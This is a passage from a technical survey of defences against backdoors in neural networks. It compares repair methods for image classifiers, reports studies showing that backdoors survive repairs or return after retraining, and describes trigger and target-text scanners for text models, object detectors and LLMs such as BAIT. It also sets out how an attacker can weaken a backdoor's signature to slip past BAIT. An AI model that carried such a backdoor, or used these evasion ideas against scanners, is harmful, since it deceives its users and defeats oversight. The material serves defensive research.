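| Patch (BadNets) | 98.3% / 84.9% | 8.8% / 83.4% | 96.7% / 82.2% | 12.3% / 83.4% |
| Blend | 99.8% / 84.8% | 34.0% / 83.1% | 89.8% / 81.2% | 13.0% / 82.3% |
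| Smooth, faint pattern | 99.2% / 85.3% | 46.9% / 83.7% | 9.4% / 82.7% | 18.3% / 83.5% |
| Each class to the next | 85.0% / 86.4% | 82.9% / 85.4% | 66.5% / 84.5% | 10.5% / 80.3% |
| Seven triggers, seven targets | 98.4% / 86.0% | No trigger found | 73.2% / 83.4% | 13.0% / 77.4% |

Zeng and colleagues treat an attack success rate near 10% as chance, because there are ten classes. By that standard, Neural Cleanse worked at least as well as I-BAU against the patch. I-BAU's advantage is greatest when many labels are targets, although it then lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points. The comparison slightly favors I-BAU, because Zeng and colleagues reported its results when its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective rival. A defender would have to choose when to stop without knowing the attack success rate.

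I-BAU also needs less data and time than Neural Cleanse. With 100 clean pictures, it reduced the success rate of a watermark trigger from nearly 100% to 4.0%, though accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the trigger's success rate at 99.9%. For backdoors with one target, I-BAU took about seven seconds on CIFAR-10 and eight on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse took 385 and 1,865 seconds because it searches every label.

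The FeatureRE study reports less favourable results for I-BAU. With ten clean pictures per class on CIFAR-10, I-BAU left attack success at 18.2% for a photo-filter trigger, and accuracy fell by about four points. For a sample-specific trigger, attack success was 10.3% and accuracy fell by about five points. On traffic signs, I-BAU nearly eliminated a backdoor triggered by a warp, but accuracy fell from 99.0% to 91.7%.

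### Choosing a repair

Reese and colleagues still described complete removal as unsolved in January 2026, so a defender has to choose among imperfect methods. The choice depends mainly on whether the search recovered a convincing trigger and how many clean pictures the defender has.

Unlearning with the recovered trigger is the best choice for a small, fixed patch with one or a few target labels, if the defender has several thousand clean pictures. At least in the models tested, it tolerates a poor match between the recovered trigger and the attacker's better than pruning does. Pruning, preferably in the last convolutional layer, makes sense when the defender can run the model but lacks the resources to retrain it. The risk is that pruning will fail as it did on Trojan Square, since the defender can't directly check whether both triggers use the same neurons.

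If there is no convincing trigger, ANP suits a defender who has a few hundred clean pictures and a similar model for tuning, and who needs to preserve accuracy. I-BAU is better when some loss of accuracy is acceptable and either the backdoor may have many targets or there are only about 100 clean pictures. Fine-Pruning is simpler than both and has worked on speech as well as pictures, but its results vary so much between networks that it is hard to recommend when the defender can run ANP or I-BAU.

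## Checking that the backdoor is gone

Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate of the trigger they planted. If the rate falls from 99% to 1%, they count the backdoor as removed. But this tests only one change to the input, and the model may still respond to others. The test also doesn't show whether a little more training would bring the backdoor back.

In practice, a defender has even weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because they can test only the trigger they recovered. That trigger can stop working while the attacker's still works, as with Trojan Square.

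The TrojAI programme added repair to its goals in 2022, after two years of work on detection. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. They say the difficulty is removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance. They advise organisations to combine safeguards, including checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and continuous monitoring.

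### Alternative triggers

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative triggers, which look different from the attacker's trigger but activate the same backdoor. They reason that a network turns many different pictures into similar internal features, so a backdoor that responds to certain features should respond to many pixel patterns.

They planted backdoors in two network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The four triggers were a white 3-by-3-pixel patch, a faint blend with a picture of Hello Kitty, a warping of the image (WaNet) and a pattern that differs from image to image (Input-Aware).

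To describe what a trigger does inside the network, they measured the features just before the final classification layer. If m_clean is the average over clean pictures and m_trig is the average over the same pictures with the trigger, the backdoor direction is

d = (m_trig − m_clean) / ‖m_trig − m_clean‖

Suppose two features average (1, 2) for clean pictures and (4, 6) for triggered ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). A picture with features (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along this direction. If a change to the picture moves its features to (5, 4), the score rises to 6.2.

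Abad and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and moved their features along d without altering any pixels. In a model with a patch backdoor, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger usually moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

They then searched for a separate small change to each picture that would produce the target label and move the features along d. Before any repair, these changes succeeded on 63% to 100% of pictures, depending on the dataset, network and trigger.

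The next step was to repair the CIFAR-10 models with two methods, BAN and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). BAN fine-tunes a model to answer correctly despite the neuron noise that BAN also uses for detection. NAD fine-tunes the backdoored model to match the attention maps of a clean "teacher" network. These maps show which parts of a picture most strongly activate a layer.

The table gives attack success rates for the repaired ResNet-18 models. Random guessing would produce the target label about 10% of the time.

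| Trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Sample-specific (Input-Aware) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

By the usual test, NAD removed all four backdoors and BAN removed at least three, but the alternative triggers still worked on most pictures. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs broke the link between the original trigger and the target label without removing the backdoor.

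They also tried unlearning with the attacker's exact trigger, which a real defender would not have. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance, except for the sample-specific trigger, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

### Backdoor or ordinary weakness?

These results show that the repaired models are easy to fool, but the backdoor may not be the reason, because adversarial examples can fool clean models too.

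Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models and found success rates close to chance. But they don't report, in the paper or its appendices, how often their feature-guided search succeeds on a model that never had a backdoor. If the search also succeeded 80% of the time on clean models, its 81% success rate after BAN would not show whether the backdoor remained.

The size of the permitted changes also matters. The main text limits them to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, about an eighth of the full range, but an appendix gives 8 as the default. The paper does not make clear which limit applies to the results for BAN and NAD.

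Moving the features along d may not rule out ordinary adversarial examples, although it was meant to. The model assigns triggered pictures to the target label, so d points towards features that favour that label, and real pictures of the target class may share some of those features. An ordinary adversarial search that did not use d still moved the features along it, though less than the feature-guided search did. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that both searches found the backdoor, but it could equally mean that d partly points towards the features the model normally uses to recognise the target class.

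Their definition of the "backdoor region" does not help, because it includes all features that the final layer assigns to the target label, so any successful adversarial example aimed at that label falls inside the region. Their claimed proof that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers is a geometric interpretation that depends on several assumptions, for instance that the trigger shifts most pictures in roughly the same direction.

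How easily a search reaches the target label is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. With a limit of 8, the ordinary search reached the target label on 97% to 99% of pictures in the CIFAR-10 models with patch, blend and warp backdoors, but on only 22% in the model with a sample-specific backdoor, even though all four backdoors worked.

In the other experiment, Abad and colleagues used the alternative triggers themselves for unlearning. On CIFAR-10, those triggers still worked more than 95% of the time afterwards for the patch, blend and warp models, in both network designs. They attribute this to a backdoor region too broad for one round of unlearning to cover. Ordinary adversarial examples might well behave the same way, because each one fits a single picture and training on it does little to change how the model classifies others.

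A search that accepts any wrong label can also make a backdoored model look clean. In the unrepaired models, it produced the target label less often than most other labels. For the warp model, only 1% of its results were the target label, compared with 100% for the feature-guided search. A defender therefore can't conclude that the backdoor is gone just because the results don't favour one label.

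### Individual changes and shared shortcuts

The alternative triggers are also different from the shortcut that Neural Cleanse looks for, because each of them fits only one picture. Write δ(x→t) for the size of the smallest change that sends a single picture x to label t. A shared change has to work on every picture, so it can't be smaller than the change that the hardest picture needs:

δ(any→t) ≥ the largest δ(x→t) over all clean pictures x from other classes

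A short path shared by all pictures is also a short path for each one, but each picture can have a short path without all of them sharing one. For example, one picture might reach the target label when a certain pixel gets slightly brighter, and another when the same pixel gets slightly darker. No single change to that pixel works on both pictures.

The difference also matters in practice, because anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign, while an attacker who uses individual changes has to compute a new one for each picture. Abad and colleagues leave the search for universal alternative triggers to future work and say finding one would be the strongest evidence for their claim.

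### The comparison with clean models

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran a similar test that did include clean models. They looked for one small adjustment to the attacker's trigger, the same for every picture, that would make it work again after a repair. The adjustment could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale.

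Six repairs were tested on seven CIFAR-10 backdoors. The adjustment raised the average attack success rate from 6.8% to 84.8% after I-BAU, from 29.0% to 97.2% after NAD, and from 57.2% to 97.6% after unlearning with Neural Cleanse, which had left four of the seven backdoors untouched. The adjustment is shared, so it is closer to a shortcut than the individual triggers are.

The next table compares the repaired models with clean ones. "Full access" means the search could use the model's weights, and "queries only" means it could use only the model's output scores.

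| Data and network | Clean, full access | Repaired, full access | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

In every case, the repaired models were easier to attack than models that had never had a backdoor, which supports the view that something of the backdoor remained. On CIFAR-10, however, most of the attack's success did not depend on a past backdoor. With a ResNet, a past backdoor raised the success rate by only nine percentage points with full access and three with queries. The evidence is much stronger on TinyImageNet, where the difference was 31 points with full access and 27 with queries.

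The 85% success rate on clean models also weakens Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in which alternative triggers succeeded between 63% and 87% of the time after repair. Zhu and colleagues had to use the same adjustment on every picture and still did about as well on models that never had a backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differed and Zhu and colleagues' pictures already contained the attacker's trigger. Even so, weaknesses that clean models also have are a serious possible explanation for much of what Abad and colleagues observed.

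Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the repaired models. They identified the neurons most related to it and compared those neurons' activations on triggered pictures. If S is a measure of similarity to the backdoored model, their coefficient for a layer is

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

and they average it over the layers. A value of 1 means that the neurons behave as they did before the repair, and 0 means that they behave as in a clean model. With similarities of 0.9 for the repaired model, 0.4 for the clean one and 1 for the backdoored one, the coefficient is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

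The coefficient stayed high after many repairs that had brought attack success close to zero, and models with higher values were generally easier to attack again. This suggests that the backdoor was dormant, but some of the similarity may exist because a repaired model inherits most of its weights from the backdoored model, whereas the clean model is a separate network. A defender can't calculate the coefficient for a suspect model, because it requires the attacker's trigger and a clean version of the model.

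### Backdoors that return with retraining

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily repaired models relearn a backdoor. They briefly retrained each CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 pictures, one to ten of which contained the trigger and had the target label. A model that still contains most of the backdoor should recover it quickly from so few examples, while a clean model should learn almost nothing from them.

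The table shows the attack success rate after this retraining. Before retraining, the rate was below 6% for every model listed. The last column is for a backdoor whose training pictures had correct labels.

| Model | Patch | Blend | Sample-specific | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Unlearning with the attacker's trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
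| ANP (pruning) | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| BTI-DBF (recovered trigger) | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 99.97% |
| PAM | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

This is better evidence of a remaining backdoor than a search for new triggers, because the clean models went through the same test and hardly changed. Starting from backdoored weights can't explain the difference, because the models that had unlearned the attacker's own trigger also started from them, and retraining changed those models as little as it changed the clean ones.

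The comparison depends on the number of triggered pictures. Min and colleagues used very few because ten pictures with the patch would have been enough to give a clean model a much higher attack success rate. The test therefore measures how much faster a repaired model learns the backdoor than a clean one, and the difference would shrink with more examples.

The BTI-DBF result is a problem for any repair based on trigger inversion. At first, unlearning with the recovered trigger worked about as well as unlearning with the attacker's own, but only the attacker's trigger gave a lasting repair. Min and colleagues infer that the recovered triggers missed some of the backdoor's features. A defender who has only a recovered trigger would not see this in the usual test.

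They looked for the cause by mixing the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in different proportions. When the repair used unlearning with the attacker's trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With the other repairs, attack success could exceed 20% when the backdoored model's share was only a little over half. Those repairs had apparently stopped too close to the original weights.

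Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), their own repair, tries to move the model further from the backdoored one. It uses triggers recovered by BTI-DBF and calculates each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is more active. Training therefore continues to correct the backdoor after the repaired model stops showing it. Average clean accuracy in these tests fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. In two harder cases, a sample-specific trigger on ResNet-50 and on TinyImageNet, attack success after retraining was about 14%.

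PAM's results may be slightly optimistic because Min and colleagues used different settings for different CIFAR-10 triggers. They suggest a defender choose the strongest setting that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed limit.

An attacker usually can't retrain a model that somebody else has repaired. But a user may adapt the repaired model to a new task with outside data, and a few pictures containing the trigger in that data could be enough to restore the backdoor.

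Min and colleagues also found changes to triggered pictures that reactivated the backdoor without retraining. The first changes they found worked on clean models too, much like an adversarial example. They then penalised changes that also fooled the model repaired using the attacker's trigger. The new changes raised attack success on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average but rarely worked on clean ones. This is stronger evidence that the backdoor survived the repair than a high success rate alone, because an ordinary weakness should have affected the clean models too.

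### What published evaluations leave out

Few papers on backdoor defences give a defender enough information to judge a repair. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 of them, published between 2018 and 2025. About 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Some of the defences only detect backdoors, so not every measure applies to all of them. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

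Measuring clean accuracy is essential because a repair can lower attack success by ruining the model. A classifier that labels every picture "frog" has an attack success rate of zero for any other target. In the review's test of I-BAU with default settings on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell almost to zero. I-BAU was still one of the steadiest defences by the review's measure of consistency, which compares attack success across datasets.

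Repairing a model that has no backdoor can greatly reduce its accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy was 39.6% after I-BAU and 68.3% after NAD, compared with 82.4% after a defence that changes the model very little.

Tests of NAD show that a defense's results on one dataset can be a poor guide to its results on another. On handwritten digits, NAD reduced attack success to between about 10% and 18% and kept accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, attack success was still around 25%, compared with 1% for guessing. On ImageNet, NAD severely reduced the model's accuracy. These tests used default settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to tune a repair.

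NAD's results also vary on the same dataset. After NAD, a blended trigger still succeeded 47.6% of the time in the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhu and colleagues, but 7.9% of the time in the alternative-trigger study. The latter study used a separate model trained on a dataset without triggers as the teacher, which may partly explain the better result. A defender who could train such a model would have little reason to repair the backdoored one.

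The same repair on the same kind of model can give different results. The review repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single successful repair may be partly luck.

Rerunning the original detector after the repair is useful only if that detector can detect the kind of backdoor involved. In the same study, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN missed successful Narcissus backdoors, whose training pictures keep their correct labels. These detectors could report that a model with such a backdoor is clean both before and after a repair that did nothing.

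### What a defender should measure

Several of the following measurements require a known trigger. A defender can make those measurements on test models of the same design as the suspect model, some with planted backdoors and some clean, and apply the same repair to all of them.

1. **Attack success for the original and recovered triggers, separately.** Pruning stopped the recovered trigger in Trojan Square but not the attacker's.
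2. **Attack success for newly found triggers.** The original triggers mostly failed after BAN and NAD, while alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. The defender should report shared and individual changes separately and state the size limit.
3. **The same search on clean models.** A small shared adjustment to the trigger succeeded 85% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 models, so only the excess over that rate is evidence of a remaining backdoor.
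4. **Attack success after brief retraining, with a clean model for comparison.** Backdoors repaired with ANP, I-BAU and BTI-DBF returned after the models saw ten triggered pictures or fewer.
5. **Clean accuracy before and after repair, for backdoored and clean models.** I-BAU left clean CIFAR-100 models with an average accuracy of 39.6%.
6. **Results on data as complex as the suspect model's.** NAD preserved accuracy on handwritten digits but severely reduced it on ImageNet.
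7. **The average and spread over repeated repairs.** Attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences in the 2025 review.
8. **Running time, including runs that did not finish.** Several defences in that review failed to finish within ten hours.

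## Applying the search to text, object detection and language models

Two features of image classifiers make trigger inversion easier. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can improve a trigger gradually, and the possible targets are few enough for the defender to try each one. Text classifiers lack the first feature, object detectors complicate the second, and language models that write their own answers lack both.

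### Turning words into numbers that can change gradually

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. BERT, a widely used text model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 10^45 possible triggers of ten tokens. Gradient descent can't move through these triggers in small steps, because there is nothing halfway between one token and another.

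PICCOLO, a method from TrojAI's Purdue team, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary. As Reese and colleagues explain, it also rewrites the word lookup as a series of matrix multiplications. The defender can then calculate how the model's output would change if one word became slightly more likely, and adjust the probabilities until sentences containing the unknown word get the suspected label.

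This produces a set of likely trigger words rather than an exact trigger. By themselves, the words may not change the model's classification of many sentences, for instance because the attacker's trigger is a longer phrase. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It examines how the model's internal summary of a sentence encodes a word's presence, and whether the final classification relies on that encoding. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9.

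### The falling temperature

Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) tries to recover actual tokens. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also starts from a mixture, whose embedding is a weighted average of all the token embeddings. Nobody can type a mixture, and because the model was trained only on real tokens, its response to one is largely arbitrary. Many mixtures produce the suspected label even in clean models.

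DBS controls how mixed the result is with a number called the temperature, λ:

α_j = exp(w_j/λ) / (sum over all tokens k of exp(w_k/λ))

Here w_j is a score that the search adjusts for token j, and α_j is that token's share of the mixture. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how the mixture changes as the temperature falls and the scores stay the same.

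| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

At a temperature of 0.25, the mixture is almost a single real token. But a search that starts at such a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't work, because small changes in the scores hardly alter the mixture. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it each time the trigger works well enough to bring the loss below a set limit. If the loss is above the limit at the next check, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the scores, and tries again.

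This backtracking relies on the fact that the attacker's trigger must have a very low loss, or the backdoor would not work. A high loss therefore means that the search is in the wrong place. In most optimisation problems, there is no way to tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere.

Lowering the temperature and backtracking both make DBS more accurate. In tests on 40 models for each of three tasks, the full method classified 92.5% to 97.5% of the models correctly. When the temperature was not lowered, DBS flagged many clean models, and accuracy fell to about 60%. Without backtracking, it missed more backdoors, and accuracy was 85% to 90%.

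### How well the search works on text

On more than 1,500 TrojAI models, DBS correctly judged whether a model had a backdoor 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the task and the set of models. The models classified reviews as positive or negative, found names in a text, or answered questions. Unlike the anomaly index, DBS works on classifiers with only two labels, because it compares the lowest loss it finds with a fixed threshold. The defender has to learn that threshold from similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

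DBS also detected backdoors whose trigger was not a fixed phrase. It classified 95% of models correctly when the trigger was a particular sentence structure, and all of them when it was a pattern of synonyms. Apparently some fixed string of tokens also activated these backdoors. Accuracy fell to 87.5% when the trigger was a phrase that worked only if every word was present, because gradient descent then has fewer partly working triggers to improve on. Each test had only 40 models, and Shen and colleagues used a higher threshold for the last attack than for the other two, so these figures may be too high.

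Ordinary words can act as natural shortcuts. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review's classification strongly towards "positive". Responding to this word is correct behavior, so the search has to exclude words like it. For the review classifiers, DBS does this by running the same trigger through a clean model and keeping the recovered words neutral there. The defender therefore needs a trustworthy model for the same task, though it can be less accurate.

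Shen and colleagues then used the recovered triggers for unlearning on 60 models, 20 for each task, with the same proportions of clean and triggered training data as Neural Cleanse. According to the paper's abstract, attack success fell from 0.987 to 0.058, although the results for the three tasks average 0.978 before the repair. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points.

| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
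|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews | 98.0% | 5.1% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| Finding names | 95.7% | 3.2% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Answering questions | 99.8% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 72.0% |

These are large reductions, but Shen and colleagues did not check whether the backdoors returned after brief retraining, as many did in image models.

### Finding objects in pictures

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A backdoor can make it misclassify an object, overlook one, report one that isn't there, or put a box in the wrong place. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues developed a search that covers all four.

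An object detector discards most of the boxes it produces. SSD, a common design, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a picture of 300 by 300 pixels, then removes those with low confidence and those that overlap a better box of the same class. On a standard collection of photographs, about eight boxes remain per picture. Each box is either kept or removed, so the final list gives gradient descent no information about how close a removed box came to being kept.

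ODSCAN therefore examines the candidates, which also makes the four effects easier to handle, because each effect consists of one or more candidates getting the wrong class. Trigger inversion already searches for this kind of error. For example, when a box seems to move, the model has reclassified one candidate from "traffic sign" to "background" and another from "background" to "traffic sign".

The search has four steps:

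1. Use the model's behaviour on clean pictures to choose a few likely pairs of source class and target label, which Cheng and colleagues call victim-target pairs. As in image classifiers, searching every pair would take too long.
2. Place a trigger on or near an object of the source class and adjust it briefly to push all the candidate boxes towards the target label. A trigger far from the object rarely has a consistent effect.
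3. Select the boxes with the highest confidence in the target label and continue with those, updating the selection as the trigger improves.
4. Decide whether the model has a backdoor from how often the final trigger works and how confident the affected boxes are.

Some object detectors respond only to a trigger of nearly the right shape, so ODSCAN restricts the trigger to a polygon and adjusts the polygon's shape as well as its colours. The recovered trigger still sometimes works only 50% to 70% of the time. Patches found on clean detectors can also work more than 50% of the time, so the last step needs the confidence scores too.

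ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy on 594 TrojAI models, 290 of them backdoored, while six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61%. In the harder of TrojAI's two object detection rounds, ODSCAN had an AUC of 0.926, and the next best entry had 0.763. It took about seven minutes per model. The other round had a ten-minute limit, and several existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, would have needed 50 hours on average.

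ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a small patch. Reese and colleagues argue that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily alter a whole scene. This argument is weaker if the attacker can edit the image files before the detector receives them.

### Triggers split between a picture and a question

Some models take both a picture and a question about it. An attacker can split the trigger so that the backdoor activates only if the picture contains one part and the question contains the other. A search that changes only the picture or only the question then has no shortcut to find, because neither change activates the backdoor by itself.

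TIJO, which Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report, searches for both parts of the trigger together and tries every possible answer as the target. The models it covers use an object detector to turn the picture into features, then combine these with the question. TIJO optimises the visual part of the trigger as a change to those features and searches for the text part by replacing tokens in the question. On models with split triggers, this raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The recovered visual part may not correspond to any patch an attacker could print, but detecting the backdoor doesn't require a printable patch.

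### Searching for the target text

A generative language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. A backdoor can make it write a particular text whenever the trigger is present. This target text takes the place of the target label, but the defender has no list of possible texts to try. LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^31 texts of just seven tokens.

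Searching for the trigger and the target text together works badly. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried it in *BAIT* with four optimisers on a backdoored LLaMA2 model. The loss jumped up and down and ended near 4.5, while the attacker's own trigger and target text had a loss of 0.1. Each token of the target text adds another goal for the trigger to meet, and a change that helps with one token can make the others worse.

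BAIT searches only for the target text, not the trigger. Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to produce the target text after the trigger, and also to follow each part of that text with the next. Suppose 1% of the training responses are the same text, which begins with "Click" and contains a malicious link. Few ordinary responses begin with "Click", so a response that does is probably the attacker's. If the defender writes "Click" after an ordinary prompt, the model will therefore tend to continue with the attacker's text, even without the trigger.

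Shen and colleagues give an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target text's token number t, when the defender has supplied all the earlier ones after an arbitrary prompt. Then, for t from 2 to m,

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

where

- ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned,
- α is the model's average probability for the whole target text when the trigger is present,
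- β is its average probability for the correct response to an ordinary prompt,
- m is the number of tokens in the target text, and
- |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

For a LLaMA3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. The attacker's next token should therefore be the most likely one at every step. A defender who has the right first token should be able to generate the rest of the text without trying every possible text.

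BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the text it is trying to recover. It adds the token to each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, chooses a likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. On a clean model, the best continuation of "Click" should depend on whether the prompt is about national parks or a recipe, so no single text is likely across all the prompts. BAIT calculates a Q-score for each recovered text, which is the average probability of its tokens, and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

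The bound assumes that ordinary responses spread their remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. In real language the spread is less even, which can mislead the search. One backdoored model had the target text "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search always chose the likelier token, which led it to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That text had a Q-score of 0.37, so the search missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimated probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

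To use fewer prompts, BAIT looks one step ahead when several tokens seem plausible. It chose "have" over "are" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. To save time, BAIT looks ahead only at moderately uncertain steps and drops a first token if the next step is very uncertain.

### BAIT's results

Reese and colleagues report a test of 125 language models, 122 of them open. On the open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the target text together. With the threshold at 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoored open model and flagged one clean one. The BAIT paper adds 28 models, for a total of 153, including 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters. BAIT classified all 20 correctly.

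Scan time depends mostly on vocabulary size, much as the running time of Neural Cleanse depends on the number of labels. A scan took 290 seconds for a LLaMA2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2,395 seconds for a Gemma model of similar size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

BAIT needs only the model's probabilities for the next token, not its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put backdoors in three closed models, and BAIT flagged all three, even though OpenAI reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It recovered two of the target texts exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which is close enough to flag the model but does not reliably show what the attacker wanted.

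BAIT doesn't recover the trigger, so a defender can't unlearn the backdoor in the usual way. They could filter the model's output for the text BAIT does recover, but the backdoor would remain in the model.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the links between the tokens of the target text. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the first such model to fall below the 0.9 threshold had a Q-score of 0.89 and an attack success rate of 91%. But its score on ordinary prompts had dropped by a third, and it wrote the target text for 9% of prompts without the trigger. The lowest Q-score among these models was 0.76, compared with 0.35 for a clean model. A lower threshold would have caught even that model, but could have raised more false alarms.

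A very small share of poisoned examples could be a bigger problem. Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors added by poisoning at least 1% of the fine-tuning examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) cites evidence that a nearly constant number of examples can poison even large models, so the share could be tiny in a large training set. If ε is one in a million and the other values stay the same, the bound for the tenth token falls from 0.78 to 0.30. BAIT might still work, but the theorem would no longer explain why. The evidence on how many are needed is mixed, since *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes earlier work in which larger models needed more poisoned examples.

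### Perfect scores and a "security crisis"

TrojAI tested language models in a round that began in April 2024 and had two versions. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in both, and its developers changed nothing for the second. SRI's team also scored 1.00, with a method that looks for memorised text. For a sequence that starts with x and continues with y, its memorisation score is

P(x, y) · ln [P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))]

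If x and y are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the score is zero. If x and y each have a probability of 0.001 but y follows x 90% of the time, the fraction is 0.0009/0.000001, or 900. A model that has memorised an attacker's sentence should give that sentence an unusually high score.

Reese and colleagues include these perfect scores in their report, but they also call large language models a "security crisis". They warn that there are too many possible inputs to search, and that a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They argue that this makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

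Both assessments can be right, because the warning is mainly about finding triggers, and neither of the winning methods looks for one. An abstract trigger is no harder for BAIT than a nonsense word if both produce the same target text. In the TrojAI round, every backdoored model had a random sentence of 5 to 20 words as its target text. Shen and colleagues state that BAIT focuses on target texts that stay the same across prompts. The perfect scores therefore show that a defender can find a memorised sentence, but they are weak evidence about backdoors that change a model's behaviour without making it produce a fixed text.

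Some clean models repeat stock phrases, much as some clean image classifiers have natural shortcuts. BAIT detected a backdoor that made a translation model write "Sorry, I cannot help you", but a chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests might use a similar sentence without having a backdoor. The clean translation model's Q-score was only 0.57, but a defender should still read the recovered text before deciding that a flagged model has a backdoor.

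### Backdoors that change behaviour

A backdoor in a model that writes code can make it introduce a security flaw with different file and variable names each time, so the inserted code has a consistent effect but no fixed text. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested BAIT on 84 poisoned code models with seven billion parameters each. Even when they supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the attacker's code in only 42.9% of the models.

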